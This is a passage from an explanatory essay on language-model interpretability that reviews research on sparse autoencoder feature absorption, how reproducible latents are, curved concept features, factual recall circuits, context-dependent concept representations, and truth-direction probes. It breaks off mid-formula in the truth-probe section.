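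The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that the model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and everything specific to the word "short" along a perpendicular direction t, both of length one. The activation at "short" is then s + t, and at other S-words it is s plus whatever is specific to them, which we can ignore. Two different SAEs can both rebuild s + t exactly:

| | Value of the "starts with S" latent | Value of the "short" latent | Sum |
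|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1, along s | 1, along t | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | 1.41, along (s + t)/√2 | 1.41 |

On other S-words, the "starts with S" latent has the value 1 in both SAEs. If a text contains 1,000 S-words and 20 of them are "short", the latent values add up to 1,020 with separate latents and about 1,008 with absorption. Both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, so the one with absorption has the lower loss. In that SAE, the "starts with S" latent can have the template s − t, which gives it the value 0 on "short" because (s − t)·(s + t) = 0.

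This calculation holds the SAE's directions at length one, as researchers usually do. Chanin and colleagues let the directions grow longer in their proof, which gives a larger saving, a drop from 2 to 1. In SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, absorption frees one of them for something else.

Absorption works so well here because the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training a tiny SAE on four made-up features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate when both were present. Even when the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time, the general latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

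The same should happen with categories. Every beagle is a dog, so a beagle latent can include the dog direction while the dog latent does not activate. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of a latent for women's names that leaves out "Lily". Someone who looked only at the names that activate this latent most would miss the exception.

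The exception for "short" seems to be only in the SAE. The model seems to use the same direction for "short" as for other S-words, and the SAE divided this direction between two latents. Chanin and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred S to other letters when asked how "short" begins. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced this preference far more than setting any other latent to zero. They then removed the part of the "short" latent that lay along the probe's "starts with S" direction and repeated the test, and the latent no longer had a significant effect.

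"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the paper on two other small models. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The paper's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent has clearly taken its place. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2, because in later layers the model has already moved the spelling information to another token.

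Spelling is a convenient test, but it is very different from a concept like dog. It is still the standard test, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a way to train SAEs with a built-in hierarchy, also uses it. Some evidence on more ordinary categories comes from images. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues set out requirements for a sensible hierarchy of latents and tested SAEs trained on visual data. One requirement is that a "tennis" latent is active whenever a "tennis racket" latent is. If the tennis latent is active on 150 of the 200 images that activate the racket latent, the pair scores 0.75. Stronger activation of the racket latent should also come with stronger activation of the tennis latent.

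The latents could generally form a sensible hierarchy, but two kinds of absorption damaged it. Some specific latents stopped the general one from activating at all. In other cases the general latent stayed active but grew weaker as the specific one grew stronger, a "soft" absorption that a simple count of active latents would miss. A low score doesn't always indicate a flaw, though, since a racket may belong to a squash player, as Grandien and colleagues point out.

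### Latents that contain other latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE would find the model's true features. These would have to be unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further).

The first test of completeness moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent improved the small SAE's reconstruction, it carried information that the small SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the small SAE already had that information and now counted it twice. In a comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 Small, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". These latents mostly improved the reconstruction, so a larger SAE does more than divide up what a smaller one has already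 found.

Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of colored shapes. An SAE can represent three colors and three shapes with six latents, but a blue square then activates two of them. If the SAE has nine latents, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favors the nine for the same reason that it favors absorption, even though being blue doesn't imply being square. Three latents then respond to blue things (blue square, blue circle and blue triangle), and none of them stands for blue in general.

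To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

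This is good evidence that the Einstein latent has parts, and the capital E is what we would expect from absorption. It's weaker evidence that these parts make up the whole concept of Einstein, because the meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. "Famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck, so what distinguishes Einstein from him may lie partly in the remaining 45%. The second SAE also limits how many latents can be active, so we have no more reason to consider its parts basic than the latents it decomposes.

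Leask and colleagues tested only two small models and no very large SAEs. They aren't sure whether a unique, complete and atomic set of features exists, and advise researchers to choose the SAE size that suits their task.

### Different latents from the same model

If SAEs find features that are really in the model, training one twice should give roughly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed that it often doesn't. They trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs so as to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if its template and its direction both had the same partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity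 is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. The figure was 42% for an SAE with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Even when nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents appeared in just one.

Many unshared latents looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and a quite different label. So a good label doesn't show that another training run would find the same latent.

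The model was identical each time, so the differences must come from the SAEs. Each SAE might find only some of the many features in the model, or the SAEs might divide up the same information differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two possibilities apart. They trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent in one SAE had a counterpart in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

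This figure is much more reassuring than 30% or 42%, but the studies aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller SAEs on a different model and compared only the latents' directions. Paulo and Belrose had found that SAEs agree less when they are larger and more when they are trained longer.

The unstable latents were also less important. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off stable latents in one test and four times as many unstable ones in another, because unstable latents are active less often. Losing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Labels for unstable latents also mentioned substrings (pieces of words) more often, 39% of the time compared with 11% for stable latents. GPT-5 was 88% accurate at telling from the label alone whether a latent was stable. A latent for a broad concept is therefore more likely to reappear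 than one for a fragment of a word, at least in GPT-2.

Gerasimov and colleagues think the unstable latents mostly reflect different ways of dividing the same space. For example, one SAE might have three latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The directions within each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none of them would count as a match.

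In the GPT-2 SAEs, the unstable latents of one run covered a space that closely matched the space covered by those of another. However, its effective dimension was about 60% of that of the full activation space, and any two spaces that large must overlap a good deal, so the match is partly expected. The result supports the view that some instability comes from runs dividing the same space differently, but it doesn't show that every unstable latent has an equivalent in the other runs.

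### Features that aren't single directions

Sometimes several latents cover one concept because the model doesn't represent the concept along a single direction. The best-known example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, arrange the days in order around a circle. This places every day between the day before it and the day after it, which would be impossible on a straight line.

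A pair of ordinary features takes up two dimensions, just as a circle does, so Engels and colleagues count something as a true two-dimensional feature only if it can't be split into simpler parts. These could be two independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a place, or parts that are never active together, such as individual breeds of dog. A circle's coordinates aren't independent, because knowing how far right a point is narrows down how high it can be. However the researchers rotated the axes, one coordinate gave at least 0.95 bits of information about the other.

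An SAE tends to break up such a circle. If Monday is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius one and the other days follow at equal intervals, Tuesday is at about 51 degrees. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down could rebuild every day, but Tuesday would need 0.62 of "right" and 0.78 of "up", a total of about 1.4. A latent pointing straight at Tuesday needs a value of only 1. An SAE with enough latents therefore does better with a separate one for each day, and no single latent reveals the circle.

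Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping latents with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and looking at the resulting shape. They also changed activations along these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results suggest that the models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A plot alone couldn't show this, because a shape in the activations needn't have any function in the model.

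In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues extend this to other concepts that vary continuously. They report the curved shapes, which they call manifolds, for colors, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Their example sentences differed mainly in the value of one such concept, so it isn't surprising that the activations varied smoothly with it. Their steering results are more convincing. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually.

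Bhalla and colleagues then built artificial data from known shapes and trained SAEs with 512 latents on it, varying the number of latents that could be active at once. With about four active, each shape was covered by a small group of latents that were all active everywhere on it. With fewer, each latent covered only a fragment. With many more, redundant latents became active together and no longer marked a specific part of the shape. SAEs on real models showed a mixture of shared and local latents, which they call "dilution". This could also explain some of the differences between training runs, because short pieces can cover a circle in many equally good ways.

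Researchers should therefore look for groups of latents as well as single ones. Similar directions aren't always enough to identify a group, so Bhalla and colleagues also use which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give another reason to look at activity. They measure how much two latents interact by multiplying the overlap of their directions by how often both are active and how strongly. In the made-up circle, the Monday and Tuesday latents have an overlap of 0.62, but if they are never active on the same token, they don't interact at all. Their directions overlap because the days are neighbors, and an SAE that forced the directions apart would lose this information.

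### How much better training helps

The most direct remedy for absorption is a nested dictionary. Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian dolls. Its latents come in groups, perhaps five. The first group has to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first two together, and so on up to all five. This pushes the first group towards general features, because it has to reconstruct the activations for every text without help from the other groups.

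This arrangement also discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. When the first group has to rebuild s + t by itself, the squared error is 1 if the "starts with S" latent supplies s, and 2 if that latent is inactive. As long as the sparsity penalty is small, training therefore favors keeping the latent active on "short". But if both latents are in the same group, the arrangement doesn't prevent one from absorbing the other.

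According to Grindrod, nested dictionaries reduce both absorption and combinations like "blue square". He also looked at the labels of 25 latents from a nested SAE for Gemma 2. The most general group had a suitably general latent for forms of "to be", but also one for error handling in a particular kind of program compilation. A latent for the word "the" was in the most specific group. Because the sample is small and the labels were written automatically, this shows only that the order of the groups doesn't always match human ideas of what is general. Grandien and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about image SAEs. They included methods that encourage a hierarchy during training, and found that absorption was still a problem.

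Differences between training runs seem easier to reduce. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained the resulting SAE a little further. This SAE rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary one, with far fewer unstable latents. The extra training made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that a few unstable directions are useful. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more between runs than those that keep a fixed number of latents active.

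However, latents that reappear across runs can still be wrong. The penalty rewards absorption regardless of the random seed, so 96 SAEs could all have a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short". An SAE can also perform well without its latents reappearing in other runs, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes in its subtitle. Researchers have to test separately whether an SAE works well, whether its latents reappear across runs, and whether they match the model's own features.

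### Do features refute holism about meaning?

Grindrod asks how SAE features bear on holism, the view in the philosophy of language that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to many other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together, and what matters is which words are neighbors. But SAE features suggest that the meaning of "king" might instead be a combination of basic parts, such as "male", "royal" and "leader", each of which has its meaning independently of the others.

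SAEs rebuild each activation by adding up features, but Grindrod argues by analogy that this doesn't prove the features are parts of meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, some columns would be identical and could be used to put together several different words. The shared column still wouldn't be part of what those words mean.

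He also thinks that most features don't look like basic parts of meaning. In one of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, the word "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby Dick* noticeably activates four latents. They respond to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The first captures nearly all of the word's meaning, so the four together hardly decompose it. A large SAE can also have many more latents than there are words in the model's vocabulary, so nothing forces it to find a small set of basic meanings. Absorption makes this worse because it can produce latents like "women's names except Lily", which is not a basic part of meaning.

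Grindrod concludes that features don't refute holism. He suggests treating them as points in the network of meanings, alongside words, with their own neighbors. He thinks this requires the features to be countable, so that each can be a separate point. That is a problem, because there is always another direction between any two directions. He answers that most of these directions don't mean anything, and that we shouldn't expect to find a meaning halfway between salt and air conditioning, for example.

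This seems right for salt and air conditioning but not for red and orange. The curved features suggest that a model can represent a whole range of colors or temperatures, and the points in between appear to have their own effects. Grindrod allows that some meanings may be continuous, such as how tall someone must be to count as "tall". A holist could also drop the requirement and describe similarity as distance between points in a continuous space, which doesn't need a list of points.

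His argument works better as a defense of holism against objections than as evidence for it. If the features depend heavily on how researchers train the SAE, they are poor evidence either for or against the view that meanings have basic parts. Holism also differs from heterogeneity, because a model could store everything it knows about dogs as relations to other words, and that knowledge could still be all of one kind.

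### How much of this is in the model?

The evidence that mismatches between concepts and features come from the SAE rather than the model is strongest where researchers could hold the model fixed or check it independently. If two SAE training runs on the same model produce different sets of features, they can't both be the unique list of that model's features. In the "short" example, the model appears to have one direction for what the SAE represents with two latents.

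Even a perfect SAE would need several latents for most concepts. A model that can tell beagles from poodles has to represent the difference, and it may need a dog feature as well. The latents that a larger SAE adds, such as "make sure", often carry information that a smaller one lacked. The model itself represents the days of the week as a circle, and the SAE affects only how many pieces the circle is split into. Nobody has measured what share of the extra latents comes from the model and what share from the SAE, and the shares probably differ between concepts. It's reasonable to suspect the SAE first when a split changes with the SAE's size or random seed, and to take the split more seriously when the model itself treats the pieces differently.

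Even a split that clearly exists in the model needn't separate different kinds of knowledge. A single prototype of Einstein could include being a scientist, being German and being famous.

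## How does context change what a model retrieves about a thing?

To finish any one sentence about Albert Einstein, a language model needs only a little of what it has stored about him. After "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in" it needs physics, and after "Einstein played the" it needs the violin. How the model gets to the right fact depends partly on word order. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so only the words before a name can change the vector at the name.

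### One name, two questions

The prompts "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan is from the country of" have the same text up to "Jordan", so the vector at "Jordan" is identical in both prompts in every layer. What the model computes at that token therefore can't depend on whether the rest of the prompt asks about his sport or his country.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposes that recall has three steps. The proposal is based on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

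1. Early layers add many attributes of the person to the vector at the last token of the name. At "Jordan", these might include basketball, Chicago and the United States.
2. The last token of the prompt ("of") takes in information about what the prompt asks for.
3. In later layers, attention at the last token reads the vector at "Jordan" and extracts the attribute that fits.

To see what a model's vector at a name contains, researchers converted it into words, using the operation that the model normally applies after its final layer to choose the next token. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a typical name also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the person or thing named. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less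 than 30%.

Some of these words are loose associations rather than facts. The words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Geva and colleagues acknowledge that converting vectors into words is only approximate, especially in early layers.

For the other two steps, they stopped the last token from attending to parts of the prompt. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers, which suggests that the last token receives information about the question before it receives the fact. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer ranked the eventual answer above every other token. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name, so attention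 does more than copy whatever is most prominent there.

### Adding up partial answers

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that attention can extract attributes that the prompt doesn't ask for. The paper mainly studied Pythia 2.8B, another small open model, and looked at its attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Some heads extracted "basketball" from "Jordan" even when the prompt asked for his country. Others responded mainly to the question and raised the scores of many countries at once, whoever the person was. Some heads did both, and MLPs raised the scores of many answers of the right type.

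The model adds up all these contributions. Suppose, with made-up scores, that the prompt asks for Jordan's country and there are only three possible answers:

| Source of the score | United States | Basketball | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The question | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

When the model converts the sums into probabilities, "United States" gets 79%. With the name alone, "United States" and "basketball" would tie at 47% each. If the prompt asked for the sport, the scores from the name could stay the same, and the question would add points to basketball and other sports. So a different question can produce a different answer without changing what the model retrieves about Jordan.

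Real models don't fit this description exactly. Chughtai and colleagues note that the question sometimes affects how strongly a head attends to the name, and they have preliminary evidence that in larger models, the heads that read the question depend more on who the person is.

The model retrieves "basketball" even when the question doesn't call for it. This resembles what Machery calls default knowledge, which comes to mind whether or not a person needs it. But the model processes the name before it reaches the question, so it may be unable to tailor what it retrieves. A better test would put the question first, as in "Which country does this athlete come from: Michael Jordan?" If the model still retrieved "basketball", we would have more reason to think that it retrieves Jordan's sport in almost any context.

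### From Dallas to Austin

By 2025, researchers could follow recall through individual features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparsely active features to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer for a single prompt. A feature's contribution is its activity multiplied by a connection weight.

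The graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" fits the additive account. In an 18-layer model, one path ran from "plays" and "sport" and raised the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Another ran from the name through features for discussions of basketball, which raised "basketball" and lowered "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either path affected the answer strongly but the other path less. The group of features for Jordan was mixed. It included features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

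Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas features seem to give later layers access to a fact about Texas, somewhat as a label does in Shea's account of concepts. However, the model also used a shortcut in addition to these two steps. When the researchers inserted features for something other than a US state, they sometimes had to activate them more strongly to change the answer, so the mechanism may not work equally well for everything that has a capital.

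Later studies have checked how common the intermediate step is and how much the answer depends on it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated method that labels and groups the features in a graph. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half involving US states and half involving countries, the method found a group for the intermediate place in 97. Human reviewers found suitable features in two of the remaining three. The step therefore seems very common for questions about capitals, although a feature can appear in a graph without the answer depending much on it.

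*ADAG* (2026) reports steering results for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers steered a group of features labeled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" had a probability of 53%, compared with 96% or 97% for groups such as "western state capitals". The main alternatives were "Oklahoma", which is probably the start of "Oklahoma City", and "Atlanta". Both are capitals of other states, so the model apparently still treated the question as one about capitals. "Austin" remained the most likely answer, perhaps because the model had another route to it, the group lacked some of the relevant features, or the steering was too weak.

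Diagrams of these graphs also leave out a great deal. The graph of the Dallas question in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has 1,182 features. A person had picked out 22 and arranged them in five groups, while an automatic method sorted 458 into eight. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

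The method is also limited because Ameisen and colleagues take the attention pattern from the original model and hold it fixed. Their graphs can show that information about Texas reached the last token, but not why attention selected it. That selection is one of the main ways context could determine what a model retrieves.

### How a prompt moves a word

Words that come before a name or noun can change its vector directly. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied this in 23 base models, which are models without further training to follow instructions. The models came from six families and had between 0.4 and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that each emphasize something different:

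| Emphasis | Prompt for "dog" |
|---|---|
| None | Thinking of the following concept: dog. |
| Category | Thinking of the conceptual category of dog. |
| Perception | Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of dog. |
| Situation | Thinking of a typical situation involving dog. |
| Affect | Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by dog. |
| Knowledge | Thinking of general world knowledge about dog. |

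Hu and colleagues subtracted a word's vector in the neutral prompt from its vector in another prompt to get the word's shift. They conclude that no single direction dominates these shifts, whereas a single vector would describe a prompt's effect if the prompt moved every word in the same way. In the four models for which they report this measure, the leading component (the direction along which the shifts vary most) explained only 7% to 15% of the variance.

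This figure understates how alike the shifts are, because a component analysis normally subtracts the average shift first. Suppose four words have the shifts (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1). The average is (3, 0, 0), and 90% of each shift's squared length lies along it. Subtracting the average leaves differences that split evenly between two directions, so the leading component explains only 50% of the variance.

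Another of their measures suggests that the average matters in real models too. Their figures correspond to typical angles of about 38 to 50 degrees between the shifts and a common direction, whereas random directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees away. A shift at 38 degrees has about 62% of its squared length along the common direction, and one at 50 degrees has about 41%. So each prompt seems to move all the words partly in a shared direction and partly in a direction specific to each word.

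The word-specific part follows some patterns. Words for concrete things, such as "carpet", tended to stay closer to the common direction than abstract words, such as "belief". Words with many close neighbors in meaning tended to move less. The rank correlations were modest, ranging from −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and distance from the common direction, and from −0.22 to −0.32 between closeness to other words and length of shift. Concreteness therefore accounts for between 4% and 17% of the variation in ranks of distance from the common direction.

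Hu and colleagues suggest that abstract words move in more varied directions because they are not strongly connected to perception. Another explanation may be that the prompts suit concrete words better, since "the sensory and perceptual properties of belief" is an odd phrase. But the pattern appeared with all five prompts, including the one about feelings and associations, which suits abstract words well enough.

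The shifts also had a similar structure in different models. Hu and colleagues tested this by predicting a word's shift in one model from the shifts of other words in that model, weighted by how similar the words' shifts were in another model. For example, if the shift of "dog" in Qwen2.5-7B has a similarity of 0.8 to the shift of "cat" and 0.2 to that of "hammer", then the predicted shift of "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B is 80% of the shift of "cat" in Llama plus 20% of the shift of "hammer" in Llama. They used 80% of the words to predict the rest, in three models. The predictions were clearly better than ones with shuffled weights, even after the researchers subtracted the average shift.

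The similarity was greater for more capable models. Hu and colleagues compared each model's shifts with those of Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in their set. This similarity correlated at 0.78 with the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation with model size was only 0.31, which could be due to chance. They caution that more capable models may also have had better training data.

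### Different knowledge or different wording?

These shifts don't yet show that a model retrieves different knowledge about dogs in different contexts. After "the sensory and perceptual properties of", the vector at "dog" may have gained only traces of "sensory" that attention copied from the prompt, and nothing about fur or barking. Hu and colleagues used only one wording for each emphasis, so we can't separate the effect of the emphasis from the effect of its wording. The colon in the neutral prompt could also contribute to the shifts, because none of the other prompts has one.

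Simple copying would move every word in much the same way, so it is a good explanation for what the shifts have in common. It is a less convincing explanation for the word-specific part, especially since that part is similar across models, but it could still produce some of it. If "carpet" attends more to "sensory" and "belief" more to "properties", the two words will move in different directions even though the model has retrieved nothing new about either.

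Hu and colleagues ran a control with scrambled prompts, which contained the same words in random order. The models then agreed much less about how words relate to one another. This shows that their agreement depends on prompts that make sense, but not that the perception prompt brings out perceptual knowledge.

Paraphrasing the prompt would be a more direct test. "Imagining the look, sound and smell of a dog" shares few words with the original perception prompt. If the original shift came from perceptual knowledge, its word-specific part should be similar with the new wording and differ from what a category prompt with similar grammar produces.

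Researchers could also check whether "barks" is easier to extract from the vector at "dog" after the perception prompt, and "mammal" after the category prompt, as should be the case if context changes what the model retrieves. Geva and colleagues' method of converting vectors into words would be a crude way to do this. If models passed both tests, they would look more like people who assemble ad hoc concepts, though barking and being a mammal could still belong to a single prototype.

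### How relations can stay the same while words move

Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts are stable because the relations between them stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each one differently. These can both be true, as a made-up example with two-number vectors shows:

| Word | Neutral prompt | New prompt | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Cat | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (−3, 3) |
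| Hammer | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | (−3, −3) |

The new prompt rotates all three vectors by 90 degrees. "Dog" and "hammer" move at right angles to each other, so no single shift describes both. But "dog" is still a distance of 1 from "cat" and 5 from "hammer".

Context can change the model's answers even when the relations stay stable. A later neuron that reads only the first number receives 4 from "dog" in the neutral prompt and 0 in the new one. It could therefore respond to "dog" in only one of the prompts, although a researcher comparing only the distances would find no difference.

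Hu and colleagues' evidence for stable relations is also indirect. They compared different models on the same prompts and found that words had similar relations in most pairs of models. This doesn't show whether the relations stay the same across prompts. For example, "dog" could be close to "wolf" in both models with the category prompt but closer to "leash" in both with the situation prompt.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared contexts within a model. They gave the model examples of descriptions paired with their words, followed by another description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which it had to produce the word "moon". They recorded the vector from which the model predicted the word, did the same for a large set of everyday objects, and calculated how similar each object's vector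 was to every other. They then changed the examples and checked whether the pattern of similarities stayed the same.

In LLaMA3-70B, the pattern of similarities between words became more stable as the number of examples grew. Its correlation with the pattern after 120 examples rose from 0.80 after one example to 0.97 after 24. Over the same range, the share of words the model got right rose from 80% to 89%. With 72 examples, the model's similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector.

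Xu and colleagues call this structure context-independent, but their contexts differed only in the order and number of examples. Every example set the same task, so the similarities may have converged partly because more examples made the task clearer to the model. Their result shows that the relations persist under changes that shouldn't matter. This is compatible with the finding of Hu and colleagues, who changed what the prompt emphasized.

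In another experiment, the researchers gave the model an example that paired the description they were about to ask about with a wrong label, such as a random word. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples about other objects, it gave the right word more often. So how the model responds to a description of the moon depends partly on what it has just read about unrelated things.

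### Do different tasks reveal the same concepts?

A stronger test of stability keeps the concepts the same and changes the task. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) did this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks: listing each item's features, choosing which of two items is more similar to a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. From each task they made a map that places similar items close together.

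People's three maps agreed well. Distances in the feature map accounted for 96% of the variation in the choice map and 84% of the variation in the ratings map, and the choice and ratings maps shared 72% of their variation. The maps from OpenAI's GPT-3 agreed less, and its ratings map accounted for less than half of the variation in either of the others. Suresh and colleagues concluded that a language model may have no coherent conceptual core behind its answers.

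But most of the inconsistency comes from the ratings. GPT-3's feature lists and choices agreed at 72%, compared with 96% for people on the same tasks, though the lowest figure for people was also 72%. The map produced from GPT-3's feature lists agreed at 89% with the one from people's lists, while its ratings agreed at only 51% with people's ratings. GPT-3, an early model, may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale. Asking models to reason step by step before answering made only some of them more consistent, and none came close to people's consistency.

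The choice of items probably made it easier for people to be consistent. Tools and reptiles are so different that any task that separates them will produce broadly similar maps, and people's maps showed much less structure within each category. People would find it harder to be consistent with a set of 30 reptiles.

Machery's hypothesis doesn't necessarily predict that people's maps should differ between the three tasks, because someone could do all three with prototypes alone. Each task is about typical features or overall similarity. To bring in theories, researchers could ask which reptiles are likely to catch the same disease, or whether a lizard would still be a lizard after surgery made it look like a snake. Similarly, a mismatch between a language model's similarity ratings and its feature lists isn't evidence that the model has several kinds of concept, because neither task requires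 causal knowledge.

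## Is there a single direction for truth?

Researchers have probably tested whether one direction works in every context more thoroughly for truth than for any other property. A truth direction is a direction in a model's activations along which true statements score higher than false ones. If a model has just one, a probe that finds it using statements about cities should also work on sums, sentences containing "not", and lies.

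### The case for one direction

Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models using sets of simple statements built from templates, such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" or "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". They recorded the vector at the period that ends each statement because changing the vectors around that point affected whether the model labeled the statement true or false.

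In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. These probes weren't just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country for the largest model is "France", which would make the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets where the likely statements tend to be false.

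Truth directions also affected the model's verdicts. Marks and Tegmark took a direction from statements about cities and their negations and added it to the model's activations on false Spanish translations. This moved the 13-billion-parameter model 85% of the way from its usual verdict on false translations to its usual verdict on true ones. But a direction for likely text also moved it 70% of the way. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish set, so this experiment doesn't clearly separate them.

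The directions for different sets of statements sometimes differed. In early layers of the same model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. A few layers later the two were roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models build up more abstract properties, such as truth, from less abstract ones, such as how closely "Beijing" and "China" are associated. Close association indicates truth in "Beijing is in China" but falsehood in "Beijing is not in China".

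### Why probes failed on negated statements

A few months earlier, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had reported that two existing methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". One was a classifier by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which was trained on statements without "not" and failed on statements with it. The language model was LLaMA 30b, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of the paper. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that these methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models had beliefs.

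Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negation with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

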